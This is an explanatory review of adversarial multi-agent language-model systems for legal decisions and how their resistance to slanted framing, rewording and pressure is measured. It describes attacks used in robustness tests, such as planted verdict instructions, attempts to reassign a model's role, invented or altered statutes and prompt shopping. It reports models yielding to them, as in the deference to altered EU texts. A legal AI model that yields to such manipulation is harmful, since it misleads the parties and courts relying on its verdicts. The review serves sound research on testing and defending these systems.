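# Opposing AI advocates in legal decisions: do competing arguments about facts and statutes protect against manipulative framing?

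## How language models decide legal cases, and why two advocates might help

In an adversarial legal decision system, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, argue opposing sides of a case. One model, called an advocate agent, argues that a person is liable, and a second advocate agent argues that the person is not. The decision comes from a judge model or from a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Researchers build these systems partly because a single model can change its verdict when someone retells the same facts in slanted language. An opposing advocate instructed to object might notice the slant, but it might also miss it or add its own.

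### What the model has to decide

The model is given a case narrative, usually a few paragraphs on who did what to whom. In the fullest version of the task, it must produce four things: the statute that applies, the clause within it, the penalty and an explanation. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, ask for all four from LexGuard, their system of opposing agents and a logic solver. Choosing the statute is hard, since several may apply to the same case. In one of their datasets, which has 55,192 Chinese cases, the average case has about 890 characters of facts and four or five applicable statutes. Other researchers set narrower tasks. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, phrase every question so that a model can answer yes or no. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large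 Language Models*, have judge models choose between the two sides of appeals on which the real judges disagreed.

A statute applies only when the facts meet all of its legal elements, which are its conditions on things like conduct, intent, harm or amount. Even then, an exception can prevent it from applying. For example, a blow that would otherwise be an assault is not one if it was struck in self-defence.

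An invented case shows how this works. Daniel Roth walks into Marta Keller's watch shop and says that he wants a present for his father, who in fact died years ago. He asks to see one of the watches in daylight. Keller hands it to him across the counter and keeps her eyes on him while he carries it to the open door. He runs. The watch is worth 8,000 euros, and a week later the police find it in his flat. Two statutes could apply, both simpler than any real ones:

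| | Theft | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Takes property out of the owner's control | Tells the owner a lie |
| Owner's part | Does not agree to give up control | Gives up control because of the lie |
| Intent | To keep the property | To keep the property |
| Penalty | Under 10,000 euros: up to three years. From 10,000 euros: two to seven years | Up to five years |
| Exception | Honest belief that the property is one's own | Honest belief that the property is one's own |

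The right answer is theft, under the clause for property worth less than 10,000 euros. One element of fraud is missing, because Keller let Roth hold the watch while she looked on but never agreed to his leaving with it. A hasty reader might overlook this and choose fraud because of the lie about the father.

Someone who wants a conviction for fraud might add a line to the narrative: "Every lawyer who has looked at this calls it a textbook fraud, and poor Mrs Keller still cries about it." This manipulative framing changes no fact that matters to either statute, so the answer is still theft. Chen and colleagues include irrelevant expert opinions, emotional wording and planted instructions to reach a given verdict among the manipulations that a legal model should withstand.

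A clerk with no such aim might tell the story backwards, starting with the police in Roth's flat, and call the watch a timepiece. This rewording is benign, and it should not change the answer either. Researchers can put both edits in the same category, although only the slanted line's author is trying to win.

A should-change edit alters the facts so that the right answer changes too. In this version, Roth says that the manufacturer has recalled the watch and has sent him to collect it. Keller packs it in its box, has him sign a receipt and says goodbye to him at the door. This time she gives up control because of a lie, so the right answer changes from theft to fraud. Tests need edits like this because a useless model that answered "theft" to every version would otherwise look perfectly steady under framing and rewording.

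Rewording a case can change its facts more easily than these versions suggest. If the original says Keller handed him the watch and the paraphrase says she "let him have" it, the paraphrase affects the one element that separates the two offences. Anyone who builds such test cases has to check each paraphrase against the statute.

### Where models already help to decide

Courts and arbitration bodies already use models for parts of this work, with a human responsible for the result. One of the most ambitious schemes is the American Arbitration Association's "AI arbitrator", which opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must opt in, and they first check the model's summaries of their submissions. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered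 About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the model then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues.

Since February 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County have had a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings (Los Angeles Times, *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, 2026). The judges must review and edit each draft. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the newspaper that this may not be enough, because a draft that arrives before the judge has taken a position greatly influences the one they take. Lawyers have long worried about judges committing to a view too early, and some have proposed opposing advocates as the remedy.

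### Two reasons for hearing both sides

The rule that a decision-maker must hear both sides is called *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Suttle and Lillis distinguish two reasons for it. Modern lawyers mostly treat the rule as a matter of fairness, because each party has a right to put its case. In its classical roots, the rule also reflected the view that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right.

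The case for artificial advocates has to rest mainly on accuracy. A program that generates a defence for Roth does not give him a hearing, because he did not choose that advocate and cannot instruct it. Steging and colleagues do see some value for the parties in being able to read the competing positions and the reasons for them, but their main argument concerns the quality of the decision. A single model typically produces a single narrative. This invites tunnel vision, in which the model settles on one reading and overlooks the others.

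Hearing both sides is pointless if the judge cannot change their mind. Suttle and Lillis also describe the opposite danger, a judge who sides with the more convincing advocate whatever the merits of the case. It is hard for a system meant to resist manipulation to avoid both dangers, because the openness that lets a good defence argument correct a slanted narrative can also let a bad argument succeed. How open a judge should be depends on the case. On a question with a clear answer, such as the original version of Roth's, a competent judge should reach that answer whatever the advocates write.

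### What happened when people heard two advocates

The legal scholar Lon Fuller defended opposing advocates as a check on the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this idea on college students in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) describes their experiment in detail.

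The case was a tavern brawl in which a man had answered an assault with force, and the student judges had to decide whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote fifty short factual statements, twenty-five for the defendant and twenty-five against him. They also led half of the students to expect guilt. According to Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's later book *Procedural Justice* in 1977, the researchers did this by reading out a series of similar cases, in most of which the act had been found unlawful. Some students then heard all fifty statements from one person. Others heard the same statements from two people at separate tables, one labelled "prosecution" and the other "defense".

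Among students without the planted expectation, hearing one presenter or two made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Biased students found the defendant guilty significantly more often when they heard one presenter than when they heard two. Damaska reports that the gap was widest partway through, when the students had heard only the incriminating statements, so the defence's reply cannot explain it. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect bias from a partisan and discount what the partisan tells them, whereas a lone presenter seems balanced and gets more trust. If they are right, the protection came largely from the listeners' suspicion, and it will carry over to a judge model only if the model similarly discounts what advocate agents say. One drawback they also report is that the side that spoke last had more influence.

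According to Crombag's summary in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker went on to claim that adversary procedure is better at establishing the facts as well as at countering bias. The 1972 experiment does not support the claim about facts because, as Damaska points out, it had no independent standard for the correct verdict. The students who resisted their bias may have reached the wrong verdict. A procedure that offsets an expectation of guilt should produce fewer false convictions, but it could still produce more errors overall. Research on language models has the same problem, since a verdict that doesn't change under pressure may have been wrong from the start.

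Damaska also objected that the students did not weigh evidence, because nobody asked them to doubt any of the fifty statements. They applied a legal standard to settled facts, which he thought was closer to closing arguments than to a trial. This is a serious criticism of a study about trials. But most model systems also work this way, with advocates who argue over a fixed narrative and call no witnesses, so the experiment resembles these systems more closely than it resembles a court.

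Diamond and Zeisel doubted that college students could stand in for adult citizens generally, and they thought the single-presenter condition was close to a parody of European procedure, in which lawyers on both sides also take part. Thibaut and Walker ran replications in France, Germany and England, but the cross-country result that the review describes concerns which procedure students preferred, not how well it countered bias. The finding that two labelled voices weakened one planted expectation in a laboratory is therefore real but narrow evidence about human judges.

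### Where opposing arguments could help

One hope is that advocates will find facts that a single reader misses. In the watch case, the deciding fact, that Keller kept her eyes on Roth, is a minor detail in the narrative. An agent assigned to argue against fraud needs that fact and is more likely to notice it.

Human evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys and buy facts about a case with points they could otherwise keep. Some were partisans, who worked for a client and had money at stake in the verdict. Others worked for the court and were told to help the judge decide fairly. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought about 26 facts on average, against about 20 for the students who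 worked for the court. When the facts were balanced or favourable, there was no reliable difference. The judge did not learn more from partisans either, since every pairing of attorneys passed on between 18 and about 20 distinct facts.

When two partisans discovered facts that split 25 to 75, the facts they presented to the judge split roughly 36 to 64, a shift towards the weaker side. Lind and colleagues note that this shift is useful when the first facts to surface happen to be unrepresentative, but harmful when they are representative, because the stronger side's case then looks weaker than it is. In an even case, one partisan facing a neutral colleague turned 50–50 into 60–40, while two partisans left the split about even, which is a fair argument for having two advocates or none. Still, partisans disclosed almost nothing that hurt their own side, and Damaska warns that a relevant fact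 may never reach the judge if neither party wants it to. The distortion may not be purely tactical, since *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article in law and social science, suggests that playing an adversarial role skews how legal actors themselves interpret the evidence.

Opposing arguments could also rule out statutes that do not apply. A model that reads about a lie and a missing watch may settle on fraud because the story sounds like fraud. An opponent can point out that nothing in the facts shows Keller giving up control, which the fraud statute requires. Chen and colleagues list theft and fraud among the pairs that models confuse, so they have their agents argue over groups of similar statutes. The student experiments did not test this use, because their judges faced a single question about self-defence. It may still be the easiest of these uses to check, since a logic solver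 can detect a missing element once somebody has written the statute as a formula.

The remaining use addresses manipulation most directly. It borrows from debate, an AI safety proposal in which two models argue so that each can expose the other's errors. When every lawyer in the narrative calls the case a textbook fraud, an advocate can reply that lawyers' opinions are not an element of fraud. The human evidence fits this use least well. In the 1972 study, the bias was in the judges' expectations, and the fifty statements were evenly balanced. With manipulative framing, the narrative itself is slanted, and both advocates read it before writing. The advocate it favours can repeat the slant, and if the same underlying model plays both parts, a sentence that misleads one advocate may well mislead the other.

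## How resistance to framing and rewording is measured

One correct verdict is weak evidence that a model resists framing. A model that answers "theft" in the watch case may have based its answer on the fact that Keller never agreed to let Roth leave, or it may answer "theft" in any case about a missing watch. Researchers therefore use paired tests, in which they run the system on a case and on an edited version of it, then check whether the law justifies any difference between the two answers.

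Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a testing method from software engineering to language models because accuracy on a held-out test set often overestimated how well the models performed. Their toolkit, CheckList, has two types of paired test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises. In an invariance test, an edit to the input should leave the answer unchanged, while in a directional expectation test it should change the answer in a particular way. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, these tests compare two outputs and don't check whether either is correct. An invariance test therefore takes little work to run, since nobody has to determine the right answer, but a system can pass it by making the same mistake twice.

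### Invariance and change alignment

Chen and colleagues apply both types of test to law. Let $f(x)$ be the system's answer to a case $x$, and suppose there are $n$ pairs, in which an edit turns case $x_i$ into $x'_i$. For should-not-change edits they measure invariance, the share of pairs on which the system gives the same answer twice:

$$\text{invariance} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x_i) = f(x'_i)}{n}$$

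For should-change edits they measure change alignment, the share of pairs on which the answer changes:

$$\text{change alignment} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x_i) \neq f(x'_i)}{n}$$

Neither the invariance score nor the change alignment score is very informative alone. A program that always answers "theft" scores 100% on invariance and 0% on change alignment, and one that picks statutes at random scores roughly the reverse.

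A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. They asked each question twelve times, varying which other questions appeared with it and the order in which the model had to answer. Across 93 contracts with one statement each, a structured-choice system called Jev gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 statements, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for only 76 statements, but just six of those answers were wrong. It was therefore consistently right on 70 statements, compared with 67 for Jev.

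Making a model steadier can also make it less responsive to facts. Researchers first saw this problem in image recognition, where *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described classifiers that keep their answer even when the image changes to show something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) then found that defences against tiny changes to handwritten digits worsened this fault so much that an attack could reduce a defended model's true accuracy to the level of random guessing.

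*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem with criminal charges, using 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In one version of each pair, the facts establish the charge. In the other, a single decisive condition differs, so they do not. Models often convicted in both versions. Adjusting a model's internal activations strongly enough to undo the false convictions also weakened its support for the justified convictions in the matching cases. Because a model can reduce false convictions simply by becoming more reluctant to convict anyone, *PROSE* reports false convictions and false acquittals separately and also tracks the results for each pair.

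A small model can be unresponsive to changes in the text it grades. In a non-legal test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded pairs of responses to health questions, where one response met a stated criterion and the other did not. It reversed its grade in only 37.7% of the pairs, though some of the pairs may have been faulty.

### Any change, or the right change?

Under Chen and colleagues' formula for change alignment, any change earns the point, whether or not the new answer is right. In the recall version of the watch case, the right answer moves from theft to fraud, and a system might respond in several ways:

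| Answer to original | Answer to edited case | Point under the formula | Edited case answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Theft | Robbery | Yes | No |
| Fraud | Theft | Yes | No |
| Fraud | Fraud | No | Yes |

The system in the third row scores the point even though it gets both cases wrong, while the system in the last row scores no point even though it gets the edited case right.

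The appendix to the same paper defines change alignment differently, as the average score on should-change edits. The researchers say they score predictions against the statutes that apply after the edit. This definition is much closer to the last column of the table, and the published numbers probably follow it. It is a better measure than the formula, but it still ignores the answer to the original case. A strict test would require both answers to be right, and only the first row would pass.

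The paper also uses "invariance" in two senses. The main text's formula and the appendix's entry for invariance under attack both count identical answers. For the other edits that should not change the answer, the appendix defines invariance as an average score, which a system could raise by becoming more accurate without becoming more consistent.

### The kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues sort edits by the part of legal reasoning they affect. Applied to the watch case, where the original answer is theft of property worth less than 10,000 euros, the main kinds look like this:

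| Kind of edit | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personal attribute | Roth is a surgeon, not a student | Unchanged |
| Rewording | A clerk retells the story in short, formal sentences | Unchanged |
| Misleading statute | The file cites a fraud provision that does not fit the facts | Unchanged |
| Immaterial fact | The shop moved to a new street last spring | Unchanged |
| Pressure on the conclusion | An outsider's opinion or a planted instruction favours fraud | Unchanged |
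| Changed element | The watch is worth 12,000 euros | Theft, two to seven years |
| Changed mental state | Roth runs off as a prank and means to return the watch within the hour | Neither offence |
| Exception | Roth honestly believes the watch is his own, stolen a year ago | Neither offence |

They also list edits that move a case across the boundary between two similar statutes, as the invented recall does.

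The 12,000-euro edit changes the clause and the penalty but not the statute. Chen and colleagues reduce every prediction to statute numbers before computing their robustness scores, so an edit like this would not affect the scores. An exact comparison can also exaggerate a change. If four or five statutes apply to a case and the system drops one minor provision, that counts the same as a switch from theft to murder.

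Counting how many answers change with a personal attribute doesn't show the direction of the change. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) therefore separates inconsistency, where the sentence changes with the attribute, from bias, where it shifts systematically in one direction. A model that is harsher to surgeons in half the cases and more lenient in the other half is inconsistent but not biased. The paper's third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, is whether the model's sentences differ more from those of real judges for some groups than for others.

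*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) limits what a language model may write, to keep rewording from altering a material fact. Its cases concern which property a bankrupt person may keep under US law. A language model proposed ways of phrasing each kind of fact, a legal professional screened them, and the researchers turned the approved ones into templates. A program fills in the templates from structured facts and computes the right answer from encoded statutes. This method required them to leave out provisions with subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and much real legal argument is about such standards.

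Misleading statutes, immaterial facts and pressure on the conclusion correspond to the steps of a legal syllogism, in which a rule and a set of facts lead to a conclusion. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, attack each step, and Chen and colleagues build on their work. Some of the attacks in *J&H* represent ordinary errors rather than deliberate manipulation, because Hu and colleagues collected mistakes that legal experts might make in practice, such as typos, legal synonyms and wrongly retrieved statutes. Chen and colleagues' own attack test is more hostile, adding text that contains invented legal authority, demands for a verdict, attempts to reassign the model's role or imitations of the expected answer format.

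The irrelevant facts used in these tests differ in how relevant they seem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) surrounds legal questions with scenic description that contains no legal terms, numbers or instructions, as a deliberately easy case. All the models tested came from OpenAI, yet the same prompt change sometimes affected them in opposite directions, so averaging across models would partly hide the effects. Servantez and colleagues use distractors that seem more relevant, such as a short stay in another state that does not change where the debtor legally lives. They test irrelevant facts and irrelevant opinions separately, then together, and compare each result with a baseline that has neither.

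These additions hardly reduced the performance of the strongest models tested, including GPT-5, on four of the five tasks. They reduced it substantially on the hardest task, working out the best way to protect all of the debtor's property. Robustness on short, simple cases may therefore not carry over to long ones. The facts in Chen and colleagues' 8,000 edited pairs average about 135 Chinese characters, less than a sixth of the length of their real cases.

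Pressure on the conclusion can be measured without knowing the right verdict. *AFL-Law*, a test suite based on 100 cases from India's Supreme Court, measures the share of cases in which an irrelevant expert cue or a slanted framing changes the verdict that the model gave to a neutral version. A change counts against the model even if it corrects a wrong verdict. This is reasonable for a measure of sensitivity, since a judge who reaches the right answer because an irrelevant expert recommended it is also unreliable. The attack success rate is a different quantity, so the two should not be compared.

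Edits that should change the decision need as much care. Wang and colleagues alter one decisive condition per pair, so a failure points to that condition. Chen and colleagues sometimes combine several edits, which makes it hard to tell which fact the system overlooked if it misses the change. One of their examples adds an intermediary, a purpose of benefit and a voluntary surrender to a bribery case. A system could also guess the answer from a case's length, because removing evidence usually makes a case shorter. To control for this, Wang and colleagues include shortened cases that still contain enough evidence to convict.

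Tests can also change the statute. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called LawShift, which tests whether models adapt their reasoning to 31 types of statutory revision. A model that had memorised which charges go with which facts would fail such a test even if it handled every edit to them.

### Changes that no edit caused

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each of 500 questions from real disputes several times. The models sometimes named different winners for the identical question, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. The contract study found the same problem in newer models.

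Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the models' inconsistency occurred even when the request stayed the same. When they varied the form of the request, GPT-5.6 Terra was consistent on 22 of 30 questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 23, so the two looked about equally sensitive. When they sent an identical request twelve times, Sonnet was consistent on 29 questions and Terra on 24. Most of Terra's inconsistency was therefore present without any edit, while most of Sonnet's appeared only when the request varied. A paired test without this baseline would not have shown the difference.

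Overall accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. In one of their comparisons, a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed nine of its 90 answers. Four changes were corrections, four were new errors and one replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer, so its accuracy stayed at 68 out of 90.

### Attack success rate and clean-correct retention

For manipulation, Chen and colleagues use two measures that depend on the right answer. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct cases that the system gets wrong after the attack. Clean-correct retention is the share of all pairs that the system gets right both without the attack ("clean") and with it.

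Suppose there are $N$ pairs. The system answers $C$ of them correctly at first, and the attack turns $F$ of those wrong. The attack success rate is $F/C$. The number still correct is $C - F$, so retention is

$$\frac{C-F}{N} = \frac{C}{N}\times\left(1-\frac{F}{C}\right)$$

In words, retention = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). Two invented systems show what follows from this:

| | System A | System B |
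|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 300 | 20 |
| Of those, wrong after it | 150 | 11 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 55% |
| Clean-correct retention | 15% | 0.9% |

System A's retention is almost seventeen times System B's, but nearly all of that gap comes from how often each system was right before it was attacked. System A's attack success rate is only five points lower. Giving System B the clean accuracy of System A would raise its retention to 13.5%, while giving it System A's attack success rate instead would raise it to only 1%.

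Retention can therefore rise through accuracy alone, so a rise does not by itself show that a system has become harder to manipulate. If System A learned to answer 600 cases correctly and still lost half of them under attack, its retention would double to 30% with no gain in resistance. Retention is still a useful measure, because someone who relies on the system wants correct answers that survive manipulation, and System A would provide more of them.

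The identity is exact only when all three numbers come from the same pairs. Suppose a system has 40% accuracy and a 25% attack success rate on one dataset, and 10% and 75% on another of the same size. Its average retention is 16.25%, but applying the identity to the averages gives 12.5%. An estimate of a system's clean accuracy calculated from published averages is therefore approximate.

Neither measure separates the effect of the attack from ordinary variation between runs. If rerunning the 300 cases System A first got right, with no attack, would have produced 40 wrong answers, the attack added about 110 failures rather than 150. The attack success rate also includes wrong answers that the attacker did not want.

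System B's rate also rests on only 20 cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for small tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20, and from about 44% to 56% for 150 out of 300. These figures give no good reason to think that either system resists attack better than the other.

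With even fewer cases, the usual method fails. If an attack flips three correct answers out of three, the standard error is zero, as though the true rate were certainly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 100%. On one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, the success rate for each type of attack is calculated from three or four initially correct cases.

More cases would narrow the intervals, but the two rates might still not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing attack success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities. They liken the mistake to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Their examples are attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies here too, because each system's rate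 covers only the cases that system got right before the attack. System B's 20 may be the easiest in the set, and an attack may be less likely to change the answer in an easy case. A fairer comparison would use only the cases that both systems got right before the attack, at most 20 here.

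## How far framing and pressure move a single model's legal decision

A single model can give different verdicts on the same case for three reasons. Its answers may vary at random, even when the text is identical. It may be sensitive to wording, so that a harmless paraphrase changes its answer. Or it may yield to pressure, such as a slanted narrative, a false citation or a user who keeps insisting that it is wrong. Opposing advocates mainly address pressure. Many published rates include every changed answer, whatever the cause, so it is easy to overstate how much an advocate could fix.

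### Random variation

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme provide the clearest measurement of how often models change their answers when asked the same legal question again. They took 500 questions from US federal appeals that split the judges two to one, and put each question to each model twenty times. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of the twenty answers differed from the rest, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to that minimum.

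A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the same considerations. In a free speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers on that point varied between runs. The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the instability. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as expected by chance.

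Every question included the strongest arguments for each party, which the researchers had told a model to present with equal force. So competing arguments do not eliminate random variation, at least in disputes that divided real judges. They may still reduce it, but the study could not test this because it had no version without arguments.

Newer models look steadier, though they were tested on different tasks. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on judgements such as whether a text is toxic. The researchers repeated identical requests, added random characters to the prompt and reversed the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

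Human judges vary too. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. The comparison favors the models, because the judges were all different people, while repeated answers from three models are more like three judges asked many times.

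### Neutral rewording

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about the ordinary meaning of words in insurance contracts. In one example, a contractor whose policy covers "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and the model has to say whether ordinary speakers would call that landscaping. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, has put similar questions to chatbots and discussed the results in his opinions.

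For each of 138 scenarios, the researchers worded the question in nine ways. They swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", added a negation, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered labelled options. They tested 15 models, and in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave each answer at least once.

That figure overstates the problem. The 15 models include the very old GPT-2 and several models trained only to continue text. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that the person is *not* covered, which the researchers concede is hard for people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios, but to all nine in only five. Even when the researchers set aside the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases.

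Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which a party tries different wordings until the model gives the answer that party wants. The manipulation lies in choosing among wordings that may each be harmless alone, so a judge who sees only the final prompt cannot detect it.

Some wordings also suggest an answer. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions from law, medicine and finance, rephrasing each question many times without changing the facts. The legal questions ask which area of law a person's problem belongs to, or whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right between 48% and 60% of the time on average, but they got between 1% and 35% of cases right under every wording. On yes-or-no questions, no model got a single case right under every wording, though this is a severe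 test because each case had more than fifty wordings.

The study also tested leading questions and misleading reasons separately. In the watch case, a leading question would be "Is this fraud?", and a misleading reason would be a reminder that Roth lied about his father. When the multiple-choice question named a wrong answer, accuracy ranged from about 28% to 61%, depending on the model. When a misleading reason came with an otherwise neutral question, accuracy was between 67% and 85%. A court could therefore avoid much of this weakness by always asking the same open question, such as "Which offence, if any, do the facts establish?" The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better.

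There is also evidence that models can apply rules competently. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which 13 models responded to both the text of a rule and its purpose, and continued to do so across different wordings, prompts and answer scales. This is compatible with the other results, because a model can respond to the right features on average and still change its answer in many individual cases.

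### Slanted narratives and outside opinions

*AFL-Law*, the test suite of 100 Indian Supreme Court cases, reports the highest rates for framing. Slanted framing changed GPT-5.4's neutral verdict in 71% of cases, and in 76% when the model used more reasoning effort. Grok 4-20-R changed its verdict every time. Irrelevant expert opinions had less effect. They changed 37% of verdicts for Grok 4-3, the most affected model, and 33% for Llama 4. Verdicts changed less often when the researchers translated the cases into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish. Extra reasoning made the Chinese and Spanish verdicts more stable but not the Hindi ones.

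If each rate covers the 100 cases once, the gap between 71% and 76% is five cases. Even if the extra effort caused five more changes and prevented none, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in sixteen. The figures suggest that more reasoning did not help, but they are weak evidence that it did harm. Some of the 71% may be random variation, because the study's published abstract does not give the rate at which verdicts changed on a rerun with the same framing. The abstract also does not quote the framings, so it is unclear whether they left out inconvenient facts or only added loaded words, which would be different problems.

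Hu and colleagues used much smaller changes, often a single sentence. They turned about 19,000 Chinese criminal cases into multiple-choice questions, each offering the correct crime and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. Their attacks on each step of the legal syllogism worked as follows:

- In the rule, they added the statute for one of the wrong crimes as a reference.
- In the facts, they replaced words with synonyms, appended elements typical of a similar crime, or added atmosphere, such as a dark night that was perfect for murder.
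- In the conclusion, they reported that someone, from a pupil to a judge, thought the defendant had committed one of the wrong crimes, or that he had committed it in the past.

Hu and colleagues found that errors in the conclusion substantially affected the verdicts, and that noise did the least damage in the middle of the prompt. Supplying relevant legal texts, asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving worked examples each helped somewhat, but none solved the problem.

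The models were weak by current standards, with GPT-3.5 the best known, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. But *AFL-Law*'s results for expert cues suggest that outside opinions still influence models' decisions. The appended elements are a more doubtful test. If someone adds to the watch case that the owner willingly gave up the property, a model that switches to fraud may be applying the law correctly to the new facts. Hu and colleagues had legal experts annotate the cases to keep the additions from changing the correct answer, but this is hard to ensure.

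Some slants have no effect. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. Professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern, although University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the influence of the defendant's attributes on them as marginal. This is only one model and one case, but it suggests that a line about Mrs Keller's tears may be less dangerous than a line about what every lawyer thinks, because the second looks like information about the law.

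A slanted account can also come from someone who believes it. In *DLawBench*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a model acts as a lawyer, interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. The 461 cases come from Chinese and American court records, but the client tells only their own version. Legal experts wrote much of the marking scheme from the courts' findings.

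GPT-5.5 performed best of 26 models. It covered about 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in the memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it resolved none of the legal issues. It accepted the client's theory that the employer owed wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. An opponent would be useful here, because an advocate for the employer would first ask where the bonus was promised. Such errors don't always come from deferring to the client, though, since a model may also misunderstand the law.

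### Misleading legal authority

An invented or altered statute is harder to resist than an opinion, because a judge is supposed to follow statutes. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions for *Sycophants in the Courtroom* about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one regulation repeals another or extends its validity. Models answered the questions from memory, with the true legal texts, and with texts in which a model had changed, for example, dates, exceptions or the relation between two laws. The instructions allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

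| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with true texts | Correct with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With the altered texts, every model except Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even with only a fifth of the text altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36%, far below its score with the true texts and below its score from memory.

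Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. Their comparison of GPT-OSS 120B with the much smaller Qwen-3 8B fits that conclusion, but the models' developers also trained them differently. Within a single family, size made little difference to performance with altered texts. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models did almost equally well. The gap in performance between true and altered texts does grow with size in both families, mostly because larger models make better use of the true ones.

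Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, so the paper's claim that this weakness is particularly severe in law doesn't hold for them. It does hold for the GPT-OSS models, which still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly when the medical context was misleading.

Following an altered statute is also not clearly a failure of judgement. A reader who sees that a regulation expired in 2019, and has no other source, will reasonably answer on that basis. The models' scores when answering from memory show that they knew many of the right answers and gave them up after reading the altered text. That is worrying if the source is doubtful, but proper if it is an official update. An advocate could help here only by looking up the authentic text. If both advocates work from the same altered file, they will probably both argue from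 the false version.

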